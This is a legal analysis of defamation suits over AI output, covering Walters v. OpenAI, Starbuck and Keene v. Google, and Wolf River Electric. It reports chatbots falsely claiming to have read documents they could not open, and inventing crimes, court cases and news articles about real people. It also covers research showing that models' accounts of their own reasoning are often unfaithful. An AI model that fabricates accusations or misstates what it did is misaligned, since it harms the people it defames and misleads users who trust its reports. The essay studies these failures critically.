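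Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them correctly. He then opened a new chat and pasted only the web address. His model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access, and ChatGPT replied that it could not retrieve documents. When he entered the address again, it apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. It then produced the complete text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, Gottlieb v. Walters, in which Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, was suing Walters. The model had only the address, which contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", so it had to invent everything else.

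Riehl had twice accepted terms of use warning that output might not accurately reflect real people. Throughout the chat, a line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew from experience that it could give "flat-out fictional" answers.

Riehl had the real complaint, so he could see at once that the summary did not match it. He searched the web for accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number that ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated case. Then he called Gottlieb, who told him that the story was "completely made up". These checks took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day, he and Walters both entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the accusation.

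The parties disagreed about what Riehl had believed in the meantime. OpenAI maintained that he immediately recognized the answer as wrong. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect Walters. Riehl's business partner also thought they could be true.

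Both accounts can be right. The complaint Riehl had proved that ChatGPT had described the wrong lawsuit, but not that nobody had filed a second one against Walters. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found such a case in nonpublic files. Only the call to Gottlieb, the supposed plaintiff, ruled that out. Riehl thus exposed the error without relying on Walters's word, but he had the source document, sat on the foundation's board and could contact the alleged victim directly, advantages that the landlord who asks a chatbot about Dana does not have.

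### Whether a reader would take the answer as fact

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary of the order by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, her reasons included OpenAI's warnings, ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and its notice that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her conclusion that a user like Riehl would not have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it". She added that Riehl had not in fact believed it.

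That last reason would disappear if the reader believed the accusation, and the others would apply only in part. Every user sees the general warnings, but if Dana's landlord uses a chatbot that searches the web, he won't see a message that it cannot open a page or that its knowledge ends too early. He may also have no way to check whether she was convicted. Even if he only half believes the accusation, he may reject her to be safe.

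Courts and scholars had disagreed about disclaimers long before this case. The American law professor Eugene Volokh wrote the fullest analysis of how libel law applies to chatbots, *Large Libel Models?* (2023). In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, posted while he was serializing a draft of that paper on his blog, he restated a point he considered particularly significant, that a statement can be defamatory even if its readers realize it may well be wrong. Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it might not be true. He also cited a 2008 Georgia decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could still reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person.

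OpenAI relied on decisions from other courts in which cautious wording defeated a claim. In one, an investment firm had written that an audit "should prove" fraud at a company. Walters replied that such cases concerned opinions and predictions, whereas ChatGPT had stated as fact that he was a defendant. This is a good answer because the investment firm's hedge qualified the accusation itself, while the line under ChatGPT's text box applied equally to the false story and to the correct summary Riehl had received earlier that day.

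AEI, an American think tank, defended the ruling in June 2025, arguing that it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. It does, but a company could then satisfy the law by displaying a disclaimer, whether or not it made fewer errors. Goldman thought the suit was so weak that Walters should never have brought it, but still noted that if these disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is nothing left to litigate. Tedone, a London lawyer, finds the result difficult to dispute on its facts, but expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people come to trust AI and use its answers at work without checking them.

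### Negligence

The court's second ground concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not depend on what the reader believed, so on the same evidence Dana would lose on this ground too.

Georgia courts judge negligence in defamation cases by what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done, with the skill normal in its profession. Plaintiffs usually need an expert to establish that standard, and Walters did not call one. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that every major language model then available to the public could hallucinate, that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors, and that no company could check each answer for accuracy as the model produced it.

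Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT would invent facts. Cason rejected this as strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. She wrote that under this theory a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake.

She was right about so broad a theory, but Walters could have argued a narrower one. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open a link, then moments later claimed to have read the document behind it. An expert might have shown that OpenAI could have prevented this failure in 2023 at a reasonable cost. Nobody offered such evidence, so the order does not settle whether a more specific negligence claim could succeed.

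Volokh anticipated such disputes. He lists as a drawback of liability that judges and juries without technical training may have to decide which designs were feasible, though he notes that they already face similar questions about cars, medicines and surgery. Goldman sees a different problem with relying on industry practice, which is that OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets the standard by which a court would judge it, while a smaller developer might struggle to meet that standard. It would also be expensive to argue over what the industry is and whether a company should have adopted a newer safeguard. Hood gave up his case because of the cost before it reached any such question.

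### Actual malice

Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters says his programme reaches 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment, which gives him an unusually good opportunity to correct a falsehood.

Walters objected that the relevant subject was embezzlement at the foundation, and that there was no public controversy about this until ChatGPT invented one. Under Georgia precedent, a defendant cannot create the controversy that makes the plaintiff a public figure. OpenAI defined the controversy much more broadly, as the work of gun-rights organizations and corruption within them. Walters's argument was stronger, because under OpenAI's definition almost any invented crime could count as part of a public figure's field. But he would have lost the case even if he had won this argument, because he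 had not proved negligence either.

Walters needed clear and convincing evidence of this state of mind. OpenAI replied that none of its employees had seen the answer before Riehl did. It also argued that a plaintiff who sues an organization must identify the individuals in it who had the required state of mind. Walters objected that this would let any company avoid liability by having a machine do the writing.

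Walters also argued that because OpenAI warned every user that ChatGPT might state falsehoods, it knew that it was circulating them. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The court treated the warnings, along with OpenAI's work to reduce errors, as evidence that the company had not been reckless. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) writes that OpenAI's "general awareness" that hallucinations sometimes occur was not enough. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI on the question of fault as well as on how a reader would understand the answer.

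The distinction between knowing that a product makes errors and knowing that one statement is false is sound, and newspapers depend on it too. But Goldman reads the order as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination can never act with actual malice. That would go too far if somebody had told the company about a specific false statement and its product kept repeating the statement. Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* treats this as a separate route to liability. The later suits by Robby Starbuck and Keene against Google test that theory. Nobody had told OpenAI about the answer to Riehl before Walters sued.

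Dana, as a private person, would not need to prove actual malice to recover for harm she could document. That harm would depend partly on whether her landlord believed the chatbot, but the landlord's belief would not show what the provider knew.

### Damages and the correction Walters never requested

Walters testified that the answer had not harmed him, and he claimed no actual damages. OpenAI's brief quotes text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" the lawsuit had brought him.

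He asked for presumed damages instead, since ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. Cason held that his own testimony had rebutted the presumption. He would also have needed to show actual malice, because she considered the accusation a matter of public concern. The case might have failed for a similar reason in England, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks that would be difficult when the statement's only reader did not believe it.

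Another reason punitive damages failed was that Walters had not requested a correction or retraction before suing, as Georgia requires of plaintiffs who want them. He argued that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly take back in a later chat what ChatGPT had written in an earlier one. The court applied the rule anyway. Walters was right that a correction would have told Riehl nothing new, but a request would have given OpenAI a chance to prevent the accusation from reaching somebody else, and it would have put the company on notice if it failed to.

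A correction could do much more good if the reader had believed the answer. OpenAI could in principle use its logs to find the chat and tell the landlord that the conviction was false. But the Georgia rule depends on the subject knowing about the statement. Walters knew by the next day because the reader had been his friend for more than ten years, while Dana might never find out.

If she did, the court's reasoning on damages would be much less of an obstacle, because she would have lost a flat, though she would need the landlord's evidence to connect that loss to the chatbot. She might also be able to claim presumed damages without proving actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed this for a false credit report sent to only five subscribers, because the report was not a matter of public concern. Walters cited the case and pointed out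 that ChatGPT had told just one subscriber about him. The case fit his claim poorly because he was a radio host accused of stealing from a national campaign group. It would better fit the claim of a prospective tenant whose conviction a chatbot had invented.

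## Starbuck and Keene v. Google: false statements after the provider was told

Nobody had told OpenAI about the false accusation against Walters before he sued. Two later plaintiffs say they warned Google and that its products kept producing false statements about them. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he began warning the company in December 2023 that its chatbot was producing fabricated claims about him. James Keene, an author and former FBI informant, says he complained three times about Google search summaries, some of which described him as serving a life sentence.

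In 2026, judges let both cases proceed. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The rulings therefore don't prove any of the allegations. Both men still have to show who read the statements and what anyone at Google knew.

### The suit against Meta

Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta before he sued Google. According to his suit against Meta, its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He learned of the error in August 2024, when, Fortune reported, a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign against the motorcycle maker posted a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A reader who quietly believed the claim would not have alerted him.

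Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologized on X and conceded that an earlier fix had not addressed the underlying problem. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether a failed fix amounts to fault, and an ordinary subject would be unlikely to get a similar offer. Google chose to fight in court, as the title of Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* suggests.

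### Twenty-two statements

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, filed in Delaware on 22 October 2025, Starbuck (2025) asks for more than $15 million over 22 statements. His complaint describes outputs from several products, but its final list of the 22 statements doesn't name the products, so the counts below are grouped by date.

| Product | Dates | Examples alleged | Part in the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
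| Bard, Google's first public chatbot of this kind | October to December 2023 | Admiration for the white supremacist Richard Spencer; arguments for executing Starbuck | Evidence that Google had notice |
| Gemma, an open model | 14 to 21 August 2025 | Accusations of raping a minor; a conviction for violating a restraining order; presence at the Capitol riot | 15 statements |
| Gemini, the consumer chatbot | 26 August to 9 October 2025 | An accusation of rape; sexual misconduct in the music industry; a 2001 assault conviction | 6 statements |
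| "Google AI", not further specified | 17 October 2025 | Shooting a man in the leg over a parking space | 1 statement |

Starbuck uses Bard's statements to show that Google knew of the problem early. He isn't suing over them, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google could be liable for them.

Many of the outputs cited nonexistent articles, some credited to real journalists. Anyone who clicked the links would have found dead pages or pages that did not mention the accusation. Such links should make a reader suspicious, but they don't prove that no woman ever accused Starbuck. He could say at once that none had, and he also showed one doubtful reader that other companies' chatbots did not repeat the claims.

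Starbuck first warned Google publicly on 13 December 2023, in a post on X that asked for a correction and tagged the company, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, asked him the same day to email her the details. He posted again on 22 February 2024, tagging a senior director for Bard, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and failed, and that she had just resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first statement in the suit came two days after the second letter, and the last came eleven weeks after the first.

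### Google's objections to the prompts

Google's spokesman replied that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading" (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*). In court, Google accused Starbuck of misusing developer tools to induce hallucinations. Mind Matters (2025), which is scornful of the argument, quotes Google's motion as saying that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the answers and that this would "foreclose any claim for defamation".

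Google has a point about the answers that only Starbuck saw. Defamation requires that a statement reach a third party, and a plaintiff who asks the question himself does not count as one. But a subject who wants to know what answers other people get from a chatbot has little choice but to ask it, and his own test does not rule out a claim over answers that others received. Starbuck also alleges that a third party entered the queries of 15 August.

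The wording of the prompts also matters, and the complaint includes few of them. One was a question about whether Starbuck had been accused of sexual assault, which a worried employer might ask. Another was a question about how many victims he had, which presupposes guilt, so an accusation in reply is weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

The argument about developer tools applies mainly to Gemma. Google publishes its weights for programmers to build on, and few members of the public would use it to look somebody up. This defence is much weaker for the six statements that Starbuck attributes to Gemini, which Google offers to everyone. In November 2025, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a rape allegation against her, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

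### Who read the statements

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion in full on 24 July (Adams, 2026). She considered three objections, concerning publication, actual malice and damages. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the motion that it can.

Publication here means that someone other than the subject received the statement. Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received any of the 22 statements, or in what circumstances. His complaint describes two people without naming them. One was a woman whose mothers' group was discussing whether to support his business causes. Another member had looked him up with Google's AI, and the woman asked him whether all those women had really accused him. The other was a stranger who believed, from something he had read on Google's AI, that Starbuck had taken part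 in the riot. Starbuck also alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements.

The woman was in much the same position as Dana's landlord, except that she asked. Starbuck cannot count the people who read the same thing and avoided him.

Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name recipients at this stage. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people would eventually have to testify and that finding them could be a problem. They could testify only to what they had read, which may not match any of the 22 statements. To connect those statements to readers, Adams relied heavily on another allegation, that Gemini gave 2,843,917 as the number of people who had received falsehoods about Starbuck.

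She also declined to follow the Walters ruling, which a Georgia judge had reached only after the parties had exchanged evidence. Under Delaware law, it is enough that the reader would understand the statement as defamatory, even if the reader did not believe it. Google asked her to take its accuracy warnings into account, but she had no evidence of which users had seen which warning.

Starbuck had less trouble with damages than Walters, who testified that he suffered no harm. Google argued that Tennessee law applied because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams found that Starbuck had still alleged enough harm, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress and Starbuck described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack his family. He had already received death threats over his activism.

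### A chatbot's account of its own programming

The figure of 2,843,917 comes from one of several statements that Gemini generated about itself in September 2025. It also generated statements that its falsehoods about Starbuck resulted from a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, and that Google was refusing to fix the problem. Starbuck presents these statements as admissions. If true, they would be strong evidence of both publication and actual malice.

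Google replied that Starbuck could not argue that its AI routinely generates false statements and also rely on the AI's statements about itself. It also suggested that he had obtained those statements with manipulative prompts. Adams would not assume either point against him. She considered it possible that the system tracks its users and has information about its own design, and that its output described both accurately. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but left it for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

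Her reasoning depends on Delaware's pleading standard, which requires only that an allegation be possible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion recorded six days after the ruling, describes the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Research on models' self-reports gives several reasons to doubt that such a statement makes the allegation any more likely to be true.

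In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. When asked to explain their reasoning, they gave plausible arguments about the subject of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human texts, separately from learning to add.

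Other experiments are more favourable to Starbuck's theory. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never used the word "risk", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained to disparage certain people might likewise be able to report that tendency. Later that year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted the internal pattern for a concept in Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. But in both studies the experimenters knew what they had put into the model, so they could tell a correct report from a guess.

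Gemini's statements about Starbuck would require three kinds of information. Its reported tendency to fabricate things about him is the most credible, although his transcripts are better evidence of it than the model's description. A model's weights do not record why executives made a decision, so Gemini could have information about a political motive only if someone had written about it in text the model had processed. The number of users would be in Google's server logs. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Gemini had a tool for querying those logs, so the figure was probably invented, as the Rolling Stone article was.

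According to Starbuck's complaint, Bard had earlier said that Google had acknowledged the error and apologized to him. Starbuck says Google did neither.

If courts gave much weight to a chatbot's confessions, a plaintiff could strengthen a weak case by questioning a chatbot until it agreed with him. The logs can show how many people asked about Starbuck, and Google's internal records are far better evidence of whether anyone meant to harm him.

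### Whose knowledge counts

Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice and, as OpenAI had argued in the Walters case, trace it to the particular people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper these would usually be the writer and the editor, but nobody at Google wrote or approved the statement that Starbuck had shot a man.

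Adams did not settle who takes their place. Google argued that the 2025 letters had gone to its legal department, not to the engineers responsible for the outputs. She answered that managing an AI product is a team effort and that the lawyers might be among those responsible for policing it. Google also pointed out that the complaint did not describe the letters' contents. Neither side had given her copies, so she considered the possibility that the letters had identified the same 22 claims and reached people who could act, and that those people had done nothing while other users kept receiving the claims.

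This reading is generous, because the second letter is dated two days before the earliest of the 22 statements. The letters could have warned Google about those claims only if its products had produced similar ones before, and the complaint includes little about their output between February 2024 and July 2025. It also doesn't date the encounters with the two readers, who may have seen their answers before Google's lawyers received any letter.

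Adams also gave some weight to the posts on X, but left open how much they prove about a later product. Google had merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and she thought the two might share a defect. She also noted that a refusal to retract can support an inference of actual malice, and that courts have treated a defendant's invention of a story as evidence of it. Invention normally shows malice because a person who makes up a source knows it is false, but a nonexistent article generated by a model shows only that the model is unreliable, unless someone at the company knew and let it continue.

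### Keene's life sentence

Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received ten years in prison. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison and gather evidence against him. The court later expunged Keene's conviction, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from the ruling in Keene's case. Keene alleges that four AI Overviews made false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Three appeared in response to a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and described him as serving life without parole for multiple convictions, as serving life for murdering three women, and as a convicted drug trafficker. The fourth appeared in response to a search asking whether he was still alive and described him as serving a life sentence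 in Butner, North Carolina.

This looks like a conflation of Keene with Hall, who is serving a life sentence in the federal prison complex at Butner. Any page about Keene's story is likely to mention both men. Each AI Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement, so a reader could have caught the error by opening the link, and so could Google once Keene had complained. Keene says he complained on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologized each time and blamed its AI.

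On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let the claims over the life sentence go forward. The statement about drug trafficking is no longer part of the case, probably because it was close to the truth. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a stricter test than Delaware's, so Keene's success at this stage is slightly more informative than Starbuck's.

Google had argued in January, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. Judge Durkin did not rely on the disclaimers because the parties disputed whether one had appeared, and Keene's lawyer had seen none in test searches. Durkin also rejected the argument that linking to a correct source makes up for a false summary. In his view, the citation gives readers a reason to trust the summary and read no further. He distinguished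 Walters because Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot he knew to be unreliable, whereas somebody who types a name into Google is looking for facts.

That reasoning fits Dana's case better than the Georgia order does, because her landlord might well use an ordinary search. But it would not help her much against a chatbot that shows a warning with every answer.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes four new statements. On 15 June 2026, more than a year after Keene first complained to Google about the life sentence, an AI Overview again said he was serving life without parole in Butner. A statement on 8 July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one on 27 September called him a former drug "kingpin". The next day, another said his old conspiracy conviction involved weapons. Keene says he never sold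 guns and was never charged with a weapons offence.

The new complaint also names people who saw the same or similar results. It puts Keene's damages at no less than $2.5 million on one page and at "$250.000.000" on another. Google had not responded by mid-October. Keene, like Starbuck, has to prove actual malice, and he argues that Google showed it by going seventeen months without an effective correction.

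### Does a report about one statement cover the next?

Keene told Google in his 2025 complaints that he was not serving a life sentence. If an AI Overview repeated that claim in June 2026, Google already had the information it needed to recognize it as false, whatever the wording. An editor who knows that a man is free cannot avoid liability by rewording the claim that he is in prison. Keene's new allegation about guns is different because, as far as anyone has described them, none of his earlier complaints concerned guns.

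Google's best answer comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court decision that created the actual malice standard. The *Times* had published an advertisement containing errors that its staff could have found by checking articles in the paper's own files. The Court held that having those articles did not prove the *Times* knew about the errors, because the people responsible for the advertisement had not consulted the files. An email in a complaints inbox is a lot like one of those articles. Nobody at Google read the June 2026 summary before it appeared, and whoever apologized to Keene in 2025 may have had no part in running AI Overviews.

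A subject's denial also does not prove that a statement is false. In 1977 a federal appeals court held, in a case involving the National Audubon Society, that a publisher does not have to believe a denial, however vehement, because people routinely deny accusations.

But the 1977 rule fits a dispute in which the publisher has a source who contradicts the person denying the claim. A reporter who has interviewed a witness may reasonably believe the witness over the accused. Google had no witness against Keene, only a Wikipedia page that did not support the claim, and it could have checked that page in a minute. He also alleges that Google told him the statements were errors. If he can prove that, Google would struggle to argue that it had no reason to believe him.

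The *Sullivan* comparison is also weaker when publication is continuous. The *Times* printed its advertisement once, whereas Google decides every day to keep running a system that answers questions about Keene, and someone there could have tested the reported search again. Google's response to his complaints would then matter. A company that tried a fix and checked the result has not been reckless merely because the error came back, which can happen for technical reasons, but a company that only apologized is in a much worse position.

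Starbuck needs a broader theory, at least if his letters did not mention the later accusations. His reports about Bard concerned a supposed admiration for Spencer and calls for his execution, so Google would not have learned from them that Gemini would invent an assault conviction. He can argue instead that Google knew its models fabricated accusations about him. The Supreme Court has described recklessness as a high degree of awareness that a statement is probably false. If nearly every accusation a system generates about one man is invented, the next one is probably false too, whatever it alleges.

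This is more than the general awareness of hallucination that was not enough in the Georgia case, because a company can act on a pattern involving one name. For instance, it could have the system withhold accusations against Starbuck unless the system had retrieved a real page supporting them. But anyone could demand the same treatment by sending enough letters, including people who want to hide real criminal convictions. A cautious provider might then block names altogether, as OpenAI offered to do for Schrems.

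Under a sensible middle position, a notice would cover the same factual claim in any wording, but would cover new accusations only if the provider had evidence of repeated invention about that person. Neither judge has gone that far, although German courts already treat a provider's duty to act as beginning with notice. Under the middle position, Keene's claim over the repeated life sentence is stronger than his claim over the guns. Starbuck's outcome would depend largely on the two letters of 2025, which the court has not yet seen.

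## Wolf River Electric and Ashley MacIsaac: errors discovered through lost business

Starbuck and Keene still have to show who read the false statements about them, but Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, learned of an error about itself from customers who had read it and left. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, the company's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024 and pressed the former customers for a reason. The customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Executives then ran the search and found the claim at the top of the results.

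The company sued Google in a Minnesota court in March 2025 under its legal name, LTL LED. An amended complaint added four company officers as plaintiffs because, as Volokh noted, some AI Overviews had named them too.

### What the cited pages contained

Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the original complaint, reproduces several AI Overviews. One stated that the company "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over misleading promises of savings, high-pressure selling and hidden fees. It linked to four pages:

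- an article in the Minnesota Star Tribune about homeowners who had paid large hidden fees for solar systems;
- a customer review on Angie's List, a site where people rate contractors;
- an announcement by the attorney general, dated 26 April 2022, of a lawsuit against ten parties in the solar business;
- a report on the same lawsuit by KROC News, which named the sellers and lenders involved.

The lawsuit was real, but Wolf River was not a defendant, and neither the announcement nor the KROC report mentioned the company. The other two pages were a Star Tribune article and a review. The complaint denies that the article reported a lawsuit against Wolf River or accused it of misleading customers about savings, but does not deny that the article mentioned the company. The review was presumably about Wolf River. Google's system therefore probably combined real criticism of Wolf River with a real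 lawsuit against other firms, which would make this a conflation. Google could argue that the real criticism would have put off some of the same customers anyway.

Other searches returned AI Overviews with different claims about a lawsuit. One dated the case to April 2022 and described it as ongoing. Another dated it to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among several solar lenders, although the company does not lend money. A third mentioned consent judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Comparing these answers might have made a customer suspicious, but most people run only one search.

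Many of the queries were suggested by Google's autocomplete, which offered phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" when someone typed the company's name. Google had objected that Starbuck's prompts were leading, but that objection is much weaker when Google supplies the leading words. Google says autocomplete reflects what other people have searched for. If so, customers worried by the false claim may have made the suggestions more prominent for later customers.

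Anyone could have caught this error by reading the attorney general's announcement or calling the office. A company knows at once whether the state has sued it, but a homeowner comparing installers has little reason to check when several other firms would provide a quote. One AI Overview carried a note that generative AI is experimental, but readers saw it only if they clicked "Show more".

The claim also spread beyond Google. In February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing the company, and a week later someone who had just interviewed for a job there replied that there were "major red flags". Wolf River Electric alleges that competitors repeated the claim to potential customers. Several AI Overviews suggested contacting the attorney general, and some customers filed complaints with that office. The company blames Google for those complaints but does not describe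 what they were about. A false report of an official investigation could lead people to file complaints that help cause a real investigation.

### What Google did after the company complained

Wolf River tried Google's correction tools before suing. The Star calls the attempts "fruitless" but does not explain what the company submitted or whether anybody replied. The complaint does not mention these attempts, which is surprising because dated reports that Google had ignored would have been some of the best evidence of negligence. It instead asks the court to declare the statements false, on the ground that search companies will not remove such material without a court order.

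Google's spokesman José Castañeda told the newspaper that Google had "acted quickly" to correct the error once it knew of it. But in November 2025, eight months after Google received the complaint, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still said that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. Google may have fixed the searches listed in the complaint and missed this one, but by then it could no longer deny knowing about the claim.

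Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it would have to prove only negligence to recover for losses it can document. It would not need to identify an employee who knew the statement was false, which is a problem that complicates Starbuck's case. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done. Wolf River could propose that, before stating that the authorities have sued a company, the system check that at least one cited page reports a lawsuit against that company. An expert would still have to show that this check was practical in 2024.

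In its complaint, Wolf River also anticipates a defence under Section 230, an American statute that generally protects websites from liability for information provided by others. It argues that Google wrote the statements itself and that they appeared nowhere else. This argument looks strong for the claim about a lawsuit, because the pages Google cited describe a lawsuit against somebody else. It would be weaker for any criticism that the AI Overview took accurately from a customer's review.

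### From $390,000 to $210 million

The original complaint itemizes these lost deals, all from the nine days up to 11 March 2025:

| Date | What the customer told the company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Had found lawsuits by searching on Google | $39,680 contract |
| 4 March | Had researched online and seen that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 proposal |
| 5 March | Was worried by Google's statements, and left although the chief executive called them false | $150,000 contract |
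| 11 March | A non-profit group, citing "several lawsuits in the last year" | $147,400 solar project and $26,644 lighting project |

These add up to about $390,000, close to the $388,000 in terminated contracts that The Star reports. Most of the customers said they cancelled because of the false claim, which is unusually direct evidence that it caused the losses. The evidence is a little weaker for the non-profit group, which is quoted mentioning the attorney general's office but not Google. The group could have heard the story from a competitor or read it on Reddit. Even then, the story probably began with Google if it had no other source, as Wolf River alleges.

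The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes two documents with the company's larger figures. In a letter served with the complaint, the company claimed $24.7 million in damages for 2024 alone. In disclosures filed on 3 June 2025, it estimated total damages at roughly $110 million to $210 million.

None of the itemized deals dates from 2024, so they cannot directly support the $24.7 million. A loss of $390,000 in nine days is about $43,000 a day. At that rate, losses from mid-May 2024, when Google opened AI Overviews to the American public, through the end of the year would total roughly $10 million. To support the larger figure, the company would have to show that it lost business much faster in 2024, or that for every customer who gave a reason, at least one more left without giving one. The second is quite possible. But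 the March rate may be too high, because the company was then looking for examples for its complaint.

It is also unclear what the figure measures. It appears as damages in the letter, but The Star describes it as nearly $25 million in lost sales. American courts generally compensate a business for lost profit, which is smaller than lost sales because the company saves the cost of panels and labour on systems it doesn't install.

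The calculation a court would need is simple in form:

lost profit = (E − A) × P × m

Here A is the number of contracts the company completed, E is the number it would have completed without the false statement, P is the average price, and m is the share of the price left after subtracting the costs the company avoided by not doing the lost work. The company's books contain A, P and m, so the dispute would be about E, which nobody can observe.

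In an invented example, a company completed 1,000 contracts in the year before the error and 900 in the year after, at an average price of $40,000 and a margin of 20%. If the company assumes it would otherwise have completed 1,000 again, it has lost 100 contracts, worth $4 million in sales and $800,000 in profit. But if similar installers that no AI Overview had accused lost 5% of their business in the same period, E falls to 950, and the loss is 50 contracts and $400,000 in profit. This comparison would matter a lot in Minnesota, because the real lawsuits and the press coverage of hidden fees may have made homeowners wary of every solar installer.

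The choice of comparison companies could also distort the result. If local competitors used the false claim to win Wolf River's customers, the error raised their sales, and comparing Wolf River with them would exaggerate its loss. Installers elsewhere in the Midwest would be a better choice.

Google's logs could improve the estimate further, because they should show when the false AI Overviews appeared, for which searches and roughly where. If cancellations rose soon after the first one appeared, and rose more among customers who had found the company by searching than among those referred by a neighbour, the false claim would be the most likely cause. Interviews with former customers would also help, although a homeowner who already wanted to get out of an expensive contract might use the alleged lawsuit as an excuse.

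The range of $110 million to $210 million is about four to nine times the claimed loss for 2024, so it presumably includes years of future losses, damages that need no proof of loss, or both. Future losses depend on how long customers keep believing the claim after Google removes it, and on the market. A federal tax credit for homeowners who bought solar systems expired at the end of 2025, which would have changed the company's sales anyway.

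### The return to state court

The $24.7 million letter has so far mattered only procedurally. The complaint asked for more than $50,000 on each of its main claims, but a federal court can take over this kind of dispute only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The defendant must request the transfer within 30 days of learning that the case qualifies. Google requested the transfer on 9 June 2025, six days after the company disclosed its larger estimate. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the request was late because the letter had given Google enough information on 14 March 2025, and he sent the case back to state court.

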